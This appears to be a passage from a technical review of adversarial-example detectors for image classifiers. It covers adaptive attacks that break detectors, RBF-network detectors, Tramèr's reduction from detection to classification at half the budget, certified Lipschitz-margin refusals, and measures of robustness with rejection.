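| The image, with an extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| The image, with a separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Inner layers, with a separate network | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| How close the features are to training images | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Whether randomly thinned networks agree | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The first two detectors caught about 98% of attacks that were not designed to evade them. The adaptive attacks succeeded every time, with changes to the input only 10% to 13% larger than those used against the undefended network.

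The fourth detector resembles an RBF network. It averages the outputs of RBF units centred on the features of training images from the predicted class, and refuses an image if the average is low. To beat it on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial input, then adjusted it until it scored higher than half the training images. The changes were large enough for people to begin to notice, which fits Fawzi and colleagues' finding that RBF kernels resist adversarial inputs well on digits. On CIFAR-10 the detector was useless, because 80% of adversarial images scored higher than the originals.

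The fifth detector switches off random units and rejects an image if the resulting networks disagree. The first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of altered images. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss so that many of these networks had to give the same wrong label, and 98% of attacks succeeded.

On CIFAR-10, this detector increased the average change an attack needed about fivefold, to 1.1. People still could not see the change, but it is more than twice the usual $\ell_2$ budget, so some of these attacks would not count in a standard test. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only detector of the ten that they had not completely broken. Feng and colleagues later found that the uncertainty of Bayesian networks did not reveal attacks on CIFAR-10, which makes this detector less promising.

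One detector worked on MNIST only because the pixels at the edges of the images are almost always black. It checked for unusual variation in directions where real digits barely vary, which mostly correspond to those edge pixels, and ordinary attacks brightened them slightly. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving those pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the same measurement showed no difference between clean and adversarial images.

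### RBF networks as detectors

In *FADER* (2022), Crecchi, Melis and colleagues attached small RBF networks to the inner layers of trained image classifiers. Earlier detectors used support vector machines with RBF kernels, which compare each image with hundreds or thousands of stored examples. An RBF network can instead learn a few good centres to compare each image with. In one MNIST detector, ten centres replaced 736 stored examples.

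One adaptive attack on detectors that can refuse inputs lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the highest-scoring wrong class. It ignores the refusal class when choosing the wrong class, so a refusal does not count as progress. It also tries several step sizes at each iteration, because with a fixed step size it often got stuck where the detector refuses every input. A CIFAR-10 detector that uses support vector machines had 95% accuracy under ordinary PGD but 53% under this attack.

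The next table gives the lower of the two accuracies under these attacks, with refusals counted as correct. The numbers after the dataset names are $\ell_2$ budgets, and each detector refused 10% of clean images.

| Detector | MNIST, 1.5 | CIFAR-10, 0.2 | ImageNet, 10 classes, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 38% | 23% |
| Support vector machine, one layer | 60% | 43% | 41% |
| RBF network, one layer | 59% | 40% | 40% |
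| Support vector machines, three layers | 71% | 53% | 55% |
| RBF networks, three layers | 62% | 40% | 55% |

The RBF detectors helped considerably on MNIST and ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 they added only two points, against attacks with less than half the usual budget. Even that gain is doubtful, because Crecchi and colleagues count a refused image as a success under attack when the detector would also have refused the original. Tramèr's definition counts such an image as a failure, which could lower each detector's figure by up to 10 points.

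The attack could probably be stronger. It maximises the gap between two scores, which does not guarantee that the wrong class's score passes the threshold. Ordinary PGD was more effective on four of the five CIFAR-10 models. The clearest benefit of the RBF networks was speed, since classifiers protected by them ran 1.2 to 3.5 times faster than those protected by support vector machines.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

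Detection seems easier than classification because the detector does not have to recover the right label. Tramèr proved that the difference is limited. Any detector with a given robust accuracy at distance $\varepsilon$ can serve to build a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at $\varepsilon/2$, and without a reject option. The classifier handles an image $z$, which an attacker may have altered, as follows:

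1. Run the detector on $z$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it refuses, search for any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If no such image exists, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust around an image $x$ at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most 4/255 to reach $z$. Every image in the search lies within 4/255 of $z$ and so within 8/255 of $x$, where the detector never accepts an image with the wrong label. The search always finds an accepted image because it covers $x$, which the detector accepts. The classifier therefore always returns the correct label.

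The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto the image, because the usual measure of a patch's size is not such a distance.

The search makes the classifier impractical, because finding an accepted image among all those nearby can be intractable for a deep network. But the classifier needs no further training or data. Tramèr argues that nobody knows how to turn extra computation alone into resistance. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, so it seems to lack data. A claim of 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 with detection should therefore be as surprising as a claim of 90% at 4/255 without detection. At the time, the best classifier without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255.

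This last step is a judgement about current methods, not part of the proof. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, have since constructed a task where computation after the input arrives provably helps. Their result relies on cryptographic assumptions and an artificial task with many valid answers per input, so it is weak evidence about image classifiers.

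### Checking published claims

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. For each one, he subtracted the rates of errors on clean images, false alarms and missed attacks from 100% to estimate the robust accuracy of the classifier it implied. For 12 of the 14, the estimate was far higher than the robust accuracy of any known classifier.

Miller and colleagues, for example, claimed at least 75% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 detector at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The claim for Li and colleagues' generative classifier implied a classifier with at least 80% at 13/255, where the best known one had 44%. An adaptive attack had already reduced the accuracy of Li and colleagues' classifier to below 5% at a smaller budget. Another detector was claimed to have at least 74% on MNIST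 at an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class.

A figure can pass this check and still be wrong. Qin and colleagues' capsule detector passes because its implied robust accuracy is below the 79% that the best classifier reaches at 4/255. Its 5% false alarms and 28.9% undetected attacks at 8/255 imply about 66%, before subtracting its errors on clean images.

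The theorem also has a converse, in which a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$. The detector refuses $z$ if the classifier gives any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of $z$ a different label. However, it may refuse every clean image on which the classifier is not robust. Certified results on CIFAR-10 fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255.

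### Certified refusals

For a network with a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the factor of two follows from the margins. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* proves that if an $\ell_2$ change of at most $\varepsilon$ alters the label, the margins before and after the change satisfy

$$m_{\text{before}} + m_{\text{after}} \le \sqrt{2}\,L\varepsilon .$$

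With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right-hand side is 0.71. If the system refuses every image with a margin below 0.36, no attack can turn an accepted image into an accepted image with another label, because the two margins would add up to at least 0.72. Guaranteeing the label without refusals would require a margin of 0.71, about twice as large.

Ordinary networks have no useful bound on $L$, so the paper's detectors estimate it separately around each input. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, they refused every successful attack in the tests, and the formal guarantee covered 62% to 82% of these attacks. However, an operator cannot check whether the guarantee applies to a live input, because the check requires the original image.

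The detectors can also refuse far too many clean images. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one of them refused 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images. Adversarially training the underlying network lowered this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Better detection came from a more robust classifier, as Tramèr's theorem would suggest. On ImageNet, with $\varepsilon$ at only 0.1, a detector on a transformer caught every attack in the test and refused 3.6% of clean images.

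*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) relies instead on a secret key. It reports detection rates of 84% to 90% under its own adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the design but not the key. This attacker is weaker than the one in a full white-box test. Applying Tramèr's check would also require the perturbation budget and the share of clean images refused.

### When a refusal is worth having

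Detection can be useful even if it is no easier than classification at half the distance, because in some uses a refusal does little harm. The Lipschitz-margin paper gives three examples: a human can review a suspicious upload, a face-recognition system can ask for a second proof of identity, and a car can stop safely, as Burruss and colleagues' model car did. In each case the system avoids a harmful mistake without recovering the right label. But someone has to handle the false alarms. Of 1,000 harmless uploads, a detector that refuses 3.6% sends 36 to a reviewer, and one that refuses 32.2% sends 322.

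An attacker may also want the system to refuse. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, note that a car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign may need a person to take over. They examined CCAT, a training method that teaches a network to have low confidence on adversarial inputs. On MNIST, the trained network refused only 1.82% of clean digits and had 75.50% robust accuracy with detection at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4. Yet changes of at most 0.02 per pixel were enough to make it refuse 99.30% of the digits, so anyone able to make such changes could put the system out of service.

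They therefore proposed a stricter measure. The classifier must label an image correctly under every change up to $\alpha\varepsilon$, and may refuse only larger ones. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Tramèr's measure, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is ordinary robust accuracy. For two classes, they proved that refusing every image close enough to the boundary gives an error no higher than the original classifier's robust error at a smaller budget. With the best width for the refusal zone, that budget is

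$$\varepsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\varepsilon .$$

If refusing a perturbed input never counts as an error, however small the perturbation, the classifier needs to be robust only at half the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, as in Tramèr's theorem. If it must answer correctly for perturbations up to $0.2\varepsilon$, it needs to be robust at $0.6\varepsilon$. The advantage of refusing therefore shrinks as the range of perturbations that require a correct answer grows.

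Other recent work also treats refusals as something to limit. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) seeks bounds on how often a learner must refuse adversarially chosen inputs to avoid ever mislabeling one. *Learning to Verify* (2026) describes judging accuracy together with the share of inputs answered. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to refuse less readily when an input has changed only slightly, and report that it lowered the combined loss from mistakes and refusals on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. They measured this using their own adaptive attacks, and their method builds on adversarial training.
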